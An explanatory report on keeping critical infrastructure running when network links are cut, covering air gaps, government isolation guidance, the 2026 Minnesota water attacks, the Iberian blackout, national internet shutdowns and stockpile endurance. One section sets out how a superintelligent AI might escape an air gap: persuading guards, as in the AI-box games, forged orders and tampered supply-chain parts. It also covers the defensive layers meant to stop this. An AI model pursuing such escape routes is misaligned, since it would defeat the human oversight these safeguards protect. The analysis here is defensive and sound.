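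Reinstalling software may not get rid of malware. The blog post *Symantec Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) warned plants hit by Stuxnet that even if they rebuilt every computer from original discs, they could bring the worm back, because the saved project files they used to reprogram their controllers could hold older copies of it. There may be no manufacturer that can supply a clean copy of a plant's own settings.

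### AI on the inside

An air gap also does not protect against software that the operator installs on purpose. Cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan wants to keep AI out of isolated critical networks altogether, according to a Computertrends report on his conference talk.

Vaughan would disconnect only systems whose takeover could endanger many lives: electricity grid control, water and sewage, settlement of national payments, air traffic control, emergency dispatch and the command of weapons. Nothing would enter these systems from outside, and data would leave only through a diode. Sites that need to communicate with each other would use private lines. He dismisses the objection that this would cost too much, noting that electricity companies own so much spare optical fibre that they rent it out.

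Vaughan would also ban AI inside these networks, although suppliers already offer AI agents for "fully disconnected" use in critical infrastructure. He would let a model read a plant's data through a one-way link but never act as a controller or operator, or have access to the valves. He cites joint advice from the NSA and CISA to pass plant data to a separate AI system. Official guidance does not amount to a ban, however. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* includes automating routine tasks and scheduling maintenance among the uses for AI agents.

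Vaughan argues that an attack a machine could stumble into on a connected system needs a person, a plan and physical presence once that system is isolated. He accepts that isolation will not stop an intelligence service with an agent inside, citing Stuxnet. The July incident supports him, since OpenAI's agents had nobody to carry a drive for them. An attack on more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota later that month also supports him. The attackers didn't need AI, because the controllers were connected to mobile modems with default passwords.

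Vaughan's answer on inconvenience is weaker. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's office computers in 2021, fuel deliveries stopped although the pipeline's controls were unharmed. Vaughan concludes that the barrier should go around equipment that can cause physical harm and leave billing connected. That would protect the pipeline from an explosion, but an attack on billing could still stop deliveries and leave drivers without petrol.

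The ban also limits defence. If an AI attacker acts within minutes, human staff may be too slow to pass the first test. In Lexington Institute's *7.24 Katherine Sutton Transcript* (2026), Sutton, the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, asks how an autonomous defence could work reliably without "creating new risks inside". Under Vaughan's rules, a model outside the gap could detect an intruder from the plant's data and raise the alarm, but a person would have to carry out any shutdown.

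An AI system inside an air-gapped network could do harm without any attacker. Wam Voster, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, predicts in Computertrends' *Chybující AI?* that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. A model that balances a power grid might misclassify a rise in demand as instability and disconnect whole regions. No such shutdown has happened yet. Voster recommends an override that only authorised operators can use. On an isolated network, the override would have to work without the model's developer, who could not see the fault or switch the model off from outside.

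Offices that handle secrets may choose to use an AI model because it is isolated. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped models because cloud-based ones raise concerns about security and privacy. A model that summarises intelligence reports controls no physical equipment, but it could still mislead the people who read its summaries, and an air gap would not prevent that.

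### Could a gap hold against a superhuman AI?

As far as anyone knows, there is no superhuman AI, meaning one far more capable than any person. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that even such a system would have to obey physics, mathematics and information theory. They summarise a 2025 report for RAND, an American research organisation.

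Their example has Alice sending Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan gets more capable, the defenders move their keys offline, block radio signals, change to encryption that should resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. This is a list of random numbers, as long as the message, that only Alice and Bob have. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 7. She adds the next digit on the pad, say 5, and sends only the last digit of the total, which is 2. In general, a message digit *m* and a pad digit *k* produce

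*c* = (*m* + *k*) mod 10.

Whatever *m* is, exactly one value of *k* gives 2, and all ten values of *k* are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns nothing about *m* from the 2, however clever it is. But Alice has to get the pad to Bob without AIvan seeing it, and she can never use the same part twice. The proof covers only secrecy, so it doesn't guarantee that a message is genuine or that a pump keeps running.

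Information theory also limits how much data can pass through a slow link. This limit is good protection against the theft of a large file but almost none against sabotage, because a harmful command can be very short. At 1,000 bits a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take about 127 years to get out, while the 120-bit command "open breaker 12" would take about an eighth of a second.

Critics reply that people are the weak point. Human attackers have crossed air gaps, and shielding against radio signals is useless if someone lets the AI through. In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began running informal games in which he played a confined AI and tried to persuade his opponents to let him out. Some did, and others refused. The conversations were private, so the games are weak evidence of how a trained guard would behave.

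Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect persuasion to be uncertain and to risk exposing the AI, and they recommend requiring several people to approve an important action. If AIvan has an independent 10 percent chance of persuading each of three people, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading them all. But a forged order from their boss might fool all three at once. If 5 percent of failures have a shared cause like this, the beta-factor formula for data centres puts the chance of all three being fooled at 1 in 171.

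The supply chain is a harder problem, because an AI might not have to persuade anyone to break a rule. A technician who fits a tampered spare part may suspect nothing, like the saleswoman who helped sell Hezbollah its pagers, and requiring three signatures on the work order won't help if the part passes inspection.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer to use up the AI's time, computing power or energy and to raise the chance that someone notices, so that people can respond. They do not promise perfect protection. Their approach is a modern version of trading space for time, and the record of air gaps gives it some support. But every attacker in that record was human, and operators would need years to add such layers to the systems a country depends on. RAND still asks on its page *Planning and Preparedness* what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

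An operator can reduce the number of deliveries without first knowing how well air gaps hold. A power station with a year's supply of tested spare parts gives an intruder fewer chances to get in than one that takes deliveries every morning.

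## Can essential services run with their network links cut?

A plant that takes few deliveries may still rely constantly on its network links. Its staff might log in through a server at head office, and its control software might check its licence with the manufacturer over the internet. If the plant cuts its links in a crisis, losing either connection could shut it down, just as an attack could.

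Running essential services without network links takes preparation, and several governments now publish advice on it. Operators have run small water systems by hand for hours or days after losing their controls. No operator has publicly shown that it can run disconnected for the three months Australia recommends, and a national electricity grid is much harder to run by hand than a water system.

### What governments recommend

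*CI Fortify*, published in October 2025 by Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, sets two goals for operators of critical infrastructure. They should be able to isolate their vital operational technology from all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running, and to rebuild that technology completely and quickly. The agency doesn't explain why it chose three months.

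CISA, its American counterpart, launched a programme of the same name on 5 May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA modelled it on the Australian advice but asks operators to be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months". CISA tells them to assume that in a conflict their telephone lines, internet and suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to their OT. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on control systems, describes the programme as being about what to do when cybersecurity fails.

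CISA and its partners in Australia, Britain and Canada followed with detailed joint advice on 28 July, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026).

All of this is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes the American programme as non-binding but predicts that it will come up in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an attack.

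Nobody has published a count of the operators that could comply, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators may struggle at first to isolate their vital systems completely. In an article that longform.social reposted, an executive at the security company Elisity claims that most operators can't list the outside companies they depend on. Elisity sells products that divide up networks, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in May 2024 that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal requirements on risk assessments and emergency plans. A utility without an up-to-date emergency plan is unlikely to have a tested isolation plan.

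CISA is piloting assessments of how well individual operators could run in isolation, but layoffs and retirements have reduced staff at the regional offices that do much of the work. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater treatment systems (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Even if CISA could assess 1,000 a year, it would need more than 150 years to assess them all.

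### How a water utility would prepare

*CI Fortify*, the Australian Signals Directorate's joint advice on isolating vital systems, has six steps. Suppose a water utility serves 60,000 people from one treatment plant on a river, with twelve pumping stations and water towers around the town.

The utility lists its vital systems, meaning the smallest set of equipment that still delivers safe water. The list includes the river pumps, the filters, the chlorine dosing and the controllers that run them, but not billing or the website.

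The utility identifies its critical customers, such as a hospital and a military base. It then sets a target for how much water it must deliver in an emergency, say 9 million litres a day instead of the usual 18 million. Favouring some customers is harder with water than with electricity, as CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters. If the hospital shares a main with 3,000 homes, the utility has to keep the whole main under pressure or supply the hospital by tanker.

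**Operators should group equipment by importance and exposure.** The chlorine controls should be on a separate part of the network from the car park cameras, so that an intruder who gets into a camera has another barrier to cross before reaching the controls.

The utility **maps every connection** into its OT, recording who owns it and what would stop without it. The list might include a contractor's remote login, a cloud dashboard and a feed of reservoir levels from a neighbouring utility. Some links will be missing from the utility's records. CISA (2026) warned in July that attackers were reaching water controllers through mobile modems that staff or suppliers had installed, some of them undocumented. Somebody may have to open the control cabinets to find the undocumented ones.

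Operators should build separation and isolation points into their operational technology (OT). Physical separation means the OT shares no working equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks. Isolation means staff can disconnect the OT and keep it running. A plant with a physically separate OT network still can't isolate it if the network needs a login server at head office.

Much of this step is removing dependencies that nobody notices while the links work. The OT may need the office network to look up machine names, set its clocks or store its manuals, so the utility has to put its own version of each service inside the isolated network. If the clocks drift too far, machines that identify one another with dated digital certificates may fail to connect. Software licences can also cause trouble later, because some recovery procedures need a licensing server that a disconnected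 plant can't reach.

Distant pumping stations are harder to isolate because they often use a telephone company's lines. The agencies advise operators to treat those lines as hostile and to encrypt everything on them with a dedicated device. Encryption keeps an intruder from reading or altering commands, but the line still goes down if the telephone network fails. The agencies rate logical isolation as "minimally effective" and accept it only as a stopgap.

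**Operators should write and rehearse an isolation plan.** The agencies illustrate this with an imaginary electricity company that cuts its links in five stages. The table adapts those stages to the water utility and gives examples of what the utility would lose.

| Stage | What the utility cuts | What changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote logins by staff and contractors | Engineers have to drive to the plant |
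| 2 | Logins to the OT from office desks | Managers phone the control room for readings |
| 3 | All links between the office and the OT | Work orders and laboratory results go on paper |
| 4 | Less important links to other utilities | Staff phone the neighbours about reservoir levels |
| 5 | Every remaining outside link | Crews visit sites that relied on outside lines |

The utility decides in advance what would trigger each stage and keeps a printed copy of the plan. It should also rehearse with all its vital systems disconnected at once. If it tests the pumps and the chlorine dosing on different days, it may not discover that each relies on the other's server.

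After cutting the links, staff have to keep testing whether any machine on one side can still reach the other, and keep looking for new routes between the networks. They also carry in more files on USB drives during isolation, and the machine that scans those drives may be missing updates.

#### Enough people for three months

Staffing may limit how long the utility can keep running. Suppose its towers hold a total of 3 million litres, enough for eight hours at the emergency rate of 9 million litres a day. If one worker needs 45 minutes to drive to each of the twelve sites and adjust the pumps, a round takes nine hours, so a tower could run dry before the worker returned. Two workers splitting the sites could finish a round in four and a half hours.

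With three people at the treatment plant, the utility has five posts to fill around the clock. There are 168 hours in a week, so at 40 hours each it needs

5 × 168 / 40 = 21 people.

If it employs ten operators and each works 60 hours a week, they can fill only

10 × 60 / 168 ≈ 3.6 posts.

The town might get through a week like this, but probably not three months. The utility could borrow workers from its neighbours, unless the same attack has left them short as well.

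### Rebuilding from clean copies

Isolation leaves any hostile code in place, which is why the Australian agency also wants operators to be able to rebuild. The FBI and the EPA gave similar advice to water utilities in July 2026, in the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Combined and put in order, the agencies' recommendations come to roughly this:

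1. Decide which machines the minimum service needs, and rebuild those first.
2. Take the firmware, settings and control programs from an offline backup that staff have already tested.
3. Check the backup itself for malicious changes before loading it.
4. Replace damaged controllers from a stock of spares kept nearby.
5. Wipe and reinstall any other machine the intruder may have reached, such as operators' screens and modems.
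6. Compare the program on each controller with the known good version, then turn the controller's key switch to the position that blocks changes.

The order of the last steps matters because turning the key locks in whatever program is on the controller. A careful engineer would also run each program with the pump's motor switched off before using it to pump water.

The third step is the weakest, because an intruder as patient as Volt Typhoon could have entered the network before the oldest backup was made. The engineers might then have to start from the plant's original design documents and work out which later changes were legitimate.

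Rebuilding can also take far longer when many utilities need it at once. Suppose the town's utility has 40 controllers, each of which takes an engineer four hours to check and reload. Two engineers would need

40 × 4 / 2 = 80 hours,

or ten working days. That easily passes the second test if the utility can run in isolation for three months. But suppose a contractor gave ten utilities the same set-up, and one attack hit them all. If they share the same two engineers, the last utility waits 100 working days, or 20 weeks. After three months, only six of the ten would be finished.

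This kind of common-mode failure is realistic. The FBI and EPA found that several victims of the July attacks had similar network set-ups from outside suppliers. The joint advice also warns that operators will compete for the same suppliers and repair teams in a crisis.

### What happened when operators lost their controls

The attack on Minnesota's water systems on 26 and 27 July 2026 tested manual operation in several towns at once. The state's IT agency confirmed to The Hacker News that the attack had affected more than 30 systems (*Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), "affected" meant that investigators had found malicious activity on a system's technology, not that every town had lost service.

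Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, had the clearest disruption. On Monday morning, a worker found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. McLaughlin reports that the city asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank while crews took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Plymouth, a much larger city, lost mobile connections to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but ran them manually. South St. Paul said in MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) that its staff immediately switched to contingency procedures and kept normal service.

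Some utilities in other states did worse. By 30 July, the FBI had reports from at least seven states, including cases of flooding and lost pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and CISA reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices. The FBI and the EPA said that how badly each victim suffered depended partly on its ability to switch to manual operation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) later reported that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that month.

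American intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible, according to several officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The government had not formally blamed anyone by mid-August.

These attacks were a fairly mild test. In most cases the FBI described, the attackers changed controllers' network addresses and passwords, which locked staff out but left the pumps intact. At least one victim also found altered control programs at several sites. An attacker who changed programs everywhere while keeping normal readings on the screens could leave staff unsure which pumps to take over.

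Even a successful response can be expensive, as an earlier attack in Kansas showed. In September 2024, criminals attacked Arkansas City's water utility, and the screens that controlled the plant went black and then showed a ransom note. The intruders had been inside for only three or four days. The city's only IT employee took the plant off the internet, and staff ran it by hand without interrupting the water supply. According to HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026), the city spent $60,000 on investigators and lawyers and $105,000 on replacing equipment and services, plus overtime.

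#### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

A large manufacturer has more to do by hand when its network links are cut. On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The intruders had got in about three months earlier through an infected email that appeared to come from a trusted customer. Hydro disconnected its plants from the network, refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

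Its smelters kept running almost normally, with more manual work. But the plants that press aluminium into window frames, car parts and other shapes depended on computers for customers' orders, and their output at first fell by about half. A week later, output was back to 70 or 80 percent of normal in most of that business, but the unit that makes building façades was still almost at a standstill. The BBC reported that some retired workers came back to show their former colleagues how to run the machines the old way.

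Hydro put the cost at 550 to 650 million kroner for the first half of 2019, or roughly $65 million to $75 million. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff could keep working from what they already knew. Staff at a pressing plant need to know which shape each customer wants, and that information was in the disconnected office systems. A water utility needs little information of this kind, but a hospital or a railway depends on it for almost everything it does.

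Hydro's experience also shows that companies may not always be able to fall back on manual skill. The retired workers of 2019 had learned their jobs before the computers arrived. A plant built in 2026 may have no retired workers with such experience to call, and some of its equipment may have no manual controls.

### Why electricity is the hard case

A waterworks can fall a few hours behind demand because its towers hold a reserve, but an electricity grid has to match supply with demand second by second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and if they slow too much, they disconnect to avoid damage. Each disconnection reduces supply further, so a grid can collapse before a person has time to react.

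Ukrainian staff restored power by hand after the 2015 cyberattack, but most of the country's grid was still running, so they had a live supply to connect to. After a total collapse, engineers have to restart the grid without one, which is called a black start. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so engineers have to begin with the few that can start alone, usually hydroelectric plants or ones with diesel generators or batteries.

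The first station sends power along a line to a larger one, which then starts too. Operators reconnect customers in small groups to keep supply and demand equal. They build several islands of live grid this way, and join two only when their frequency, voltage and phase match.

A small island is much less stable than a national grid. When an operator connects more demand than the generators are supplying, the frequency begins to fall at about

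*f* × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*) hertz per second,

where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the extra demand and *S* is the capacity of the generators. *H* measures the energy stored in their spinning parts, as the number of seconds for which it could supply their full output.

Suppose an operator connects a district that uses 50 megawatts to an island with 500 megawatts of generators, with *f* = 50 and *H* = 3. The frequency starts to fall at

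50 × 50 / (2 × 3 × 500) ≈ 0.83 hertz per second.

If the generators did not respond, the frequency would fall to 47.5 hertz in about three seconds, and many European power stations may disconnect at that level. On a continental grid with 300,000 megawatts of generators, connecting the same district would lower the frequency 600 times more slowly. The operator of the smaller grid therefore has to know roughly how much demand closing each switch will add. That is difficult after a long blackout, because every fridge and heater in the district starts at once.

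#### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids on 28 April 2025. The times below, all in Spanish local time, come from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generation in the Granada area disconnects, and further losses follow |
| 12:33:21 | The main power lines between France and Spain disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids have collapsed |
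| 12:44 | The first line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | The link with Morocco is live again |
| 16:11 | Portugal's first black-start station succeeds after failed attempts |
| 17:26 | Portugal's second black-start station succeeds |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal finishes restoring its transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | Spain finishes restoring its transmission grid |

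The grid collapsed within 27 seconds of the loss near Granada. No operator could have noticed the problem, agreed on a response and disconnected anything in that time, so the grid could pass the first test only through automatic protection. But that protection made the collapse worse. When voltage rose too high, power stations disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage up further. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack.

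Restoring the transmission grid took just under 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain, which had help from two neighbours whose grids were still running. Portugal had no such help at first, because its only land border is with Spain. It depended on two black-start stations, which can start without outside power, and nearly four hours passed before the first was successfully feeding the grid. The Portuguese government later arranged for two more stations.

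#### Talking during a restart

A restart also needs communications, because operators have to tell each power station when to start and each substation which switches to close. But telephone networks need electricity, so they can fail along with the grid. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw internet use in Portugal fall by half when the power went out. Within five hours, as backup batteries ran down, internet use was about 90 percent below normal.

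European Union rules therefore require grid operators and the main power stations to have voice links that work for at least 24 hours without outside electricity. Spain's restart took 15 and a half hours, so the grid passed the second test with about eight and a half hours to spare. A harder restart could use up that margin. Great Britain's standard requires the grid operator to be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours, but allows five days to restore the whole country.

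The Spanish and Portuguese engineers had undamaged equipment, reliable readings and no opponent. An adversary already inside a grid's networks could damage the equipment and falsify the readings. One false frequency reading might lead an operator to connect too much demand and lose the island. With access to the telephone network, which the Chinese state-sponsored group Salt Typhoon has had in the United States, the adversary could also cut off the control room halfway through the restart.

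In November 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an exercise on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Power engineers and security specialists had to restart a small grid after a simulated blackout of several weeks while mock attackers kept interfering. The exercise used real substations and cables, but it covered only one small island, and the experts were already in place. No country has tried to restart its full grid with an opponent in its network.

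Electricity companies are also harder to isolate than waterworks. A town's water system can often run alone, but a grid operator has to exchange data with power stations and neighbouring grids to keep supply and demand balanced. At the last stage of an isolation plan, a region would have to run on its own generators, without the kind of outside supply that let Spain begin restarting its grid within 11 minutes.

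### When a whole country disconnects

A government can also cut the links at the border and keep domestic networks connected. Iran has done this more thoroughly than any other large country. It spent over a decade building a network that can run banking, government websites, and ride-hailing and messaging apps on servers inside Iran.

During its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's government cut off almost all foreign internet traffic for several days. A government spokeswoman cited cyberattacks on banks and said that the enemy was controlling drones over the internet. Shortly before the shutdown, a hacking group that many researchers link to Israel claimed to have destroyed data at Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank. The group also took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Disconnecting after these attacks could block new commands from abroad, but it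 could not recover lost data or money.

The two cuts of 2026 were much longer. The authorities imposed the first on 8 January, mainly to control nationwide protests, and access partly returned after about three weeks. In the first days they also cut mobile calls and many domestic services. The second began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and also lasted for weeks.

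Once the domestic network was running, Iranians could use bank cards and local apps, but businesses that depended on foreign websites or customers largely stopped. Many small shops sell through Instagram, and online sales reportedly fell by about 80 percent in January. Exporters struggled to reach buyers, and programmers lost access to foreign software libraries and tools.

Iran's communications minister put the cost of the January cut at about 5 trillion tomans a day, or roughly $36 million. NetBlocks, a London group that monitors internet access, estimated more than $37 million. Iran's economy produces about $1 billion a day, so both figures come to less than 4 percent of output. If the daily cost stayed the same, three months would cost about

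$36 million × 90 ≈ $3.2 billion,

or a little under 1 percent of a year's output.

That figure may be too low for a longer cut. Companies can live on savings and old stock for a few weeks, but more would close in the second and third months. In the January estimates, the damage from the cut is also hard to separate from the damage done by the protests and the government's response. A country that relies more on foreign cloud services than sanctioned Iran does would probably lose a larger share of its output.

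Russia has prepared for disconnection since its 2019 "sovereign internet" law, which requires regular exercises. In a December 2024 test, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services, and some Russian ones, for about a day. The test showed that the state could block traffic to a region, but it was too short to show whether hospitals or factories there could operate under such a block for months.

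Since 2025, Russian regional authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet to hinder Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate. Card payments, taxis and cash machines that relied on those networks also failed. In September 2025 the government introduced a list of approved services that should stay available during a cut, including its own portal and some shops and banks. Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, estimated that Russia's shutdowns in 2025 cost $11.9 billion. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the length of each cut by an assumed loss to the economy. It is especially uncertain where people could switch to a fixed line.

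Cutting a country's foreign network links does little to stop an adversary that is already inside its domestic networks. NotPetya, which arrived through a Ukrainian accounting program, would still have spread among Ukrainian companies if the country had cut its foreign links on the morning of the attack. The domestic network that keeps banks and government offices running during a cut can also carry hostile code between them.

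A country's network border is also hard to close completely. Tens of thousands of Iranians owned smuggled Starlink terminals, which connect directly to satellites, and some kept working in January despite government jamming. An intruder could use a terminal the size of a large book to send commands to a network that everyone else believed was offline.

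## How long would offline reserves last, and could isolated industry refill them?

A region that has cut its links lives on what it has stored and what it can still make. To calculate its endurance, planners divide the stock of each input by the amount the region draws from it each day, and take the lowest result:

endurance = smallest value of stock ÷ (daily use − daily local output).

If local output covers all the use of an input, that input never runs out and drops out of the calculation.

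Suppose a region has 9,000 units of fuel, uses 100 a day and produces 40. The stock shrinks by 60 a day and lasts 150 days. If rationing halves daily use to 50, the stock shrinks by only 10 a day and lasts 900 days. The table adds two other inputs.

| Input | Stock | Daily use | Local output | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 9,000 | 100 | 40 | 150 days |
| Fuel, with use halved | 9,000 | 50 | 40 | 900 days |
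| Grain | 5,400 | 20 | 0 | 270 days |
| Water-treatment chemicals | 900 | 30 | 0 | 30 days |

The region can last only 30 days before its waterworks runs out of chemicals, and neither rationing fuel nor buying more would extend that. If the region stored six times as many chemicals, they would last 180 days, but fuel would run out after 150. Rationing fuel would then let the region last the full 180 days.

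Thirty days is a realistic figure for chemicals. A design standard that ten American states share recommends storage space for at least that much.

Local output is the least reliable number in the formula. Under rationing, a fall in fuel output from 40 to 35 cuts 900 days to 600. The refinery may also need the input that ran out. If it depends on treated water and stops on day 30, the region has used 1,800 units of fuel by then and has 7,200 left. Without rationing, these last another

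7,200 / 100 = 72 days,

so the fuel runs out after 102 days instead of 150.

Some inputs are easy to make on site. A waterworks can produce its own chlorine by passing electricity through salt water. A town that needs 9 million litres of water a day, at 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, uses 18 kg of chlorine a day. Making that takes roughly 63 kg of salt a day, or 5.7 tonnes for three months, which fits on one lorry. But a waterworks that draws from a river also needs a chemical that makes dirt clump so that the filters can catch it, and this chemical would probably run out next.

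### What countries have in store

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a rule that resembles the endurance formula. It requires each of its 32 member countries to hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its average net imports in the previous year. The region in the table imports 60 units a day, so it would have to hold 5,400. If imports stopped, that would last 90 days with its own production continuing, but only 54 days without it.

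Some of the stock may be out of reach, because a country can count oil stored abroad toward its required reserves, as well as "tickets", which are contracts that give it the right to buy someone else's oil in a crisis. If a third of the 5,400 units is abroad when the region is cut off and its own production stops, the rest lasts 36 days. Ordinary commercial stocks count too, though the IEA deducts 10 percent for oil that can't be used, such as oil at the bottom of tanks. Net exporters don't have to hold reserves.

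The system faced its largest test in 2026. On 11 March, after the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels. According to Rigzone's *IEA Expects Quick Release of Asia Pacific Oil Stocks*, the United States expected to need about 120 days to deliver its share of 172 million barrels, or about 1.4 million a day. An oil analyst quoted in Reuters' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (2026) thought the world could draw at best 4 to 6 million barrels a day from all its stocks, against a crude shortage of 5 to 8 million.

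A large reserve is therefore not enough if the oil comes out too slowly. The region in the table needs 60 units a day from its tanks. If its pumps and pipelines can deliver only 45, it is short from the first day, however much oil the tanks hold. An intruder who controlled the pumps could cause such a shortage by slowing them.

Lorries can't run on crude oil, so crude reserves are of little use if refineries have stopped. According to IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, each country can choose between holding crude and refined products, although European Union members must hold at least a third as refined products. By October diesel was the scarcest fuel, and IEA members agreed to release it first. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) put their remaining government stocks at about 1.1 billion barrels, of which just over 200 million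 were diesel.

Countries refill reserves slowly, so one crisis leaves them with less for the next. Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية* reported in November that International Energy Agency members had drawn 349 million barrels since March and expected to reach about 420 million by the end of February 2027. The American reserve fell from around 415 million barrels in March to 284 million in October, its lowest level since 1982, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerated oil reserve release due to tight diesel market*. An adversary already inside American networks could have waited until then to act.

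#### Finland's stockpiles

Finland stockpiles food as well as fuel. In April 2026, the National Emergency Supply Agency reported in *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* that the country had at least five months of fuel and nine months of food grain. Finland also produces 80 percent of its food. The agency's fund of about €2 billion, or roughly €360 per resident, pays for the system, and most of the money is tied up in stockpiles.

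Nine months of grain will not feed a city for nine months if the mills have no electricity or the bakeries have no clean water. The National Emergency Supply Agency's director general says in its *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* that energy, transport, digital systems, food and water increasingly depend on one another. The agency wants more reliable supplies of fertiliser and pesticides, shops that can stay open during disruptions, and better back-up systems for water. It also warned that a shortage of plastic could affect food supplies, because food needs packaging.

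Medicine reserves can run out early if they depend on other supplies. Finland requires drug companies and hospitals to keep reserves, which its 2008 law set at three, six or ten months' normal use, depending on the drug. The Finnish Government's later proposal, *Act amending the Act on Mandatory Reserve Supplies of Medicines*, would update the list of drugs and let the regulator approve smaller stocks in some cases. Insulin must be refrigerated, and most types last only about four weeks at room temperature. In a power cut, a hospital with six months of insulin but one week of generator fuel would have usable insulin for about five weeks.

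### Large transformers

Large transformers change the voltage of electricity entering or leaving the main grid. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order. No cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed one, but Russian missiles and drones have destroyed many in Ukraine.

Before the pandemic, a buyer typically waited 7 to 14 months for a power transformer (Fayyaz, *24+ Month Lead Times*, 2026). *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, put the wait at two to four years. In mid-2025 the average was 128 weeks, or 144 for the type that connects a power station to the grid (Power Magazine, *Transformers in 2026*). In January 2026 the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, spoke of waits of up to 40 months (S&P Global, *No peak demand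 in sight for booming power grid demand*, 2026). In May, pv magazine (2026) cited analysts who put the longest waits at four years.

Most of that time is spent waiting in a queue, because data centres, new power stations and the replacement of old equipment have all raised demand, and several new American factories will not open until 2027 or 2028. In an emergency, a government could move a damaged substation to the front of the queue. One broker told Power Magazine that there is no real shortage and that he could deliver a substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings, which is still longer than Finland's grain reserve would last. He earns a margin on each sale, and the magazine could not easily check his claim.

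Under the second test, a region with 150 days of endurance fails if it has to wait 128 weeks, or about 900 days, for a replacement transformer. It needs a spare or another route for the power. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security tested a set of spare transformers designed for fast transport. Crews moved them by road from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in under a week.

Suppose a country has 100 interchangeable transformers, of which 1 percent fail each year. During a 128-week wait for replacements, it should expect about 2.5 failures. If it has five spares and the failures are independent, the chance that the spares won't be enough is about 4 percent. An attack that destroyed 20 transformers at once would leave it 15 short. But many transformers are not interchangeable, so the country would need more than five spares even for ordinary failures.

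### How far back do clean copies go?

Data doesn't run out as fuel does, but backups have a limit of their own. If an intruder has been inside for *D* days and the oldest backup is *R* days old, a clean copy can exist only when

*R* > *D*.

A utility that keeps backups for 90 days would have no clean copy after an intrusion as long as Volt Typhoon's, even if it followed its backup policy.

A utility can keep backups going back seven years by storing only 49 copies: a daily one for 30 days, a monthly one for 12 months and a yearly one for seven years. If an intruder got in five years ago, the newest clean copy would be between five and six years old.

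Engineers can find that copy in six tests, without checking all 49, if the intruder's changes appear in every copy made after a certain date. They test the middle copy, then search the newer half if it is clean or the older half if it isn't, and repeat. At two days a test, the search adds 12 days to the rebuild time. It works only if the engineers know what to look for.

The utility can take its programs and settings from the six-year-old copy, but it needs newer customer records to send out accurate bills. It can take those from a recent copy after checking them for unauthorized changes. Most pump control programs rarely change, so staff can also compare what is on the controller with a signed printout, which nobody can alter over a network.

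#### Working on paper

Ireland's public health service had to work largely on paper in 2021 after criminals encrypted much of its network on 14 May. They had first got in 57 days earlier. Hospitals cancelled appointments, and doctors wrote out test requests by hand. The criminals handed over the decryption key after six days, but recovering every server took until 21 September, according to the consultancy PwC's review for the health service. That was 130 days, well over the three months that Australia wants operators to be able to run in isolation.

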